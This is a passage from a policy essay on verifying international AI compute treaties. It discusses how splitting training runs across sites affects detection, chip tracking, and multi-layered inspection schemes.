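The 145-day version of the reference run, split across 20 sites, would then draw 182 MW in total instead of 140 MW, but only about 9 MW per site. A one-year version would draw 72 MW instead of 55 MW, or 3.6 MW per site.

No measurement supports the 30 percent figure, and the penalty could be much higher for sites with slow connections. Google's multi-campus runs used the company's own fast network. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralized run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, even with specialised AI chips. If the reference run represents the frontier, that decentralized run used about 5e23 FLOP, which is already within a factor of two of the strictest proposed treaty limit.

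The same essay reports an estimate from *Plan A* that training one frontier model on ordinary phones and computers would take 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world, which is more than any government could use secretly.

More sites also give inspectors more chances to find one. If they had only a 5 percent chance of finding each site, and the chances were independent, they would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of 20. One discovery might lead them to the others through shared suppliers or staff. Splitting a cluster protects a cheater only if each small site is much harder to find than one large site would be.

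Legal definitions can cover training runs divided among several sites more easily than satellites can detect them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count chips in many locations as one cluster if a single organisation controls them. Under this rule, a state couldn't avoid a cluster limit just by spreading its chips across more buildings, but inspectors would still have to find enough of the chips to prove a violation.

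### Tracking chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart list power grid analysis among the methods intelligence agencies could use to find undeclared sites. They don't expect it to help much in finding a training run split across sites, because many existing data centers already have as much power capacity as a site with 5,000 H100s would need. They think a search for data centers might work if an agreement only had to cover sites with more than 50,000 chips. Otherwise, they recommend tracking the chips, since fewer than 20 factories make the leading ones.

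Chip tracking would start with a gap, because millions of AI chips already exist and no central register has followed them from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors could bring all new chips under control, they would only have to search for those that existed when the agreement began. The hidden stock could not grow, and it would shrink as chips failed, but it would still include modern chips that a patient cheater could run for years.

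Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, so that an agreement doesn't depend on any one method. Their report draws on published research and 18 interviews with experts. Three layers are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement.

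Each layer deals with hidden clusters differently. For example, chips could require regular approval to run, or inspectors could check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. But Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the technical layers until engineers have done much more work on them. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner, although nobody knows how effective they would be against a small, loyal group.

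Several imperfect detection methods can be strong together if they fail independently. For example, three methods that each have a 50% chance of exposing a hidden cluster would together miss it only one time in eight. But the three methods that rely on people may not fail independently, because a government that can keep its staff from talking to inspectors may also be able to keep them from talking to foreign agents.

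The proposal covers large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as the work that thousands of leading chips can do over several months. Five thousand H100s could do about 3e25 FLOP in six months, so the reference run is well within the proposal's scope, and the strictest treaty limit is far below that amount. A very slow run could count as large-scale use without needing a large-scale cluster. Nine hundred H100s, for example, would reach 1e26 FLOP in about nine years, and inspectors who looked only for clusters of thousands of chips could miss them.

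None of these studies calculates how the length of a run affects the risk of a leak. Stretching out the run may not help the cheater, at least in a simple model where the yearly risk of a leak is proportional to the number of staff, and the number of staff to the number of chips. The reference run takes about 40,000 chip-years on H100s, whether the cheater uses 100,000 chips for 145 days or 10,000 for four years, so the total risk is the same. In practice, the longer run would be riskier because even a small site needs some guards, technicians and managers, although this would be offset to some extent because a small team is easier to choose for its loyalty.
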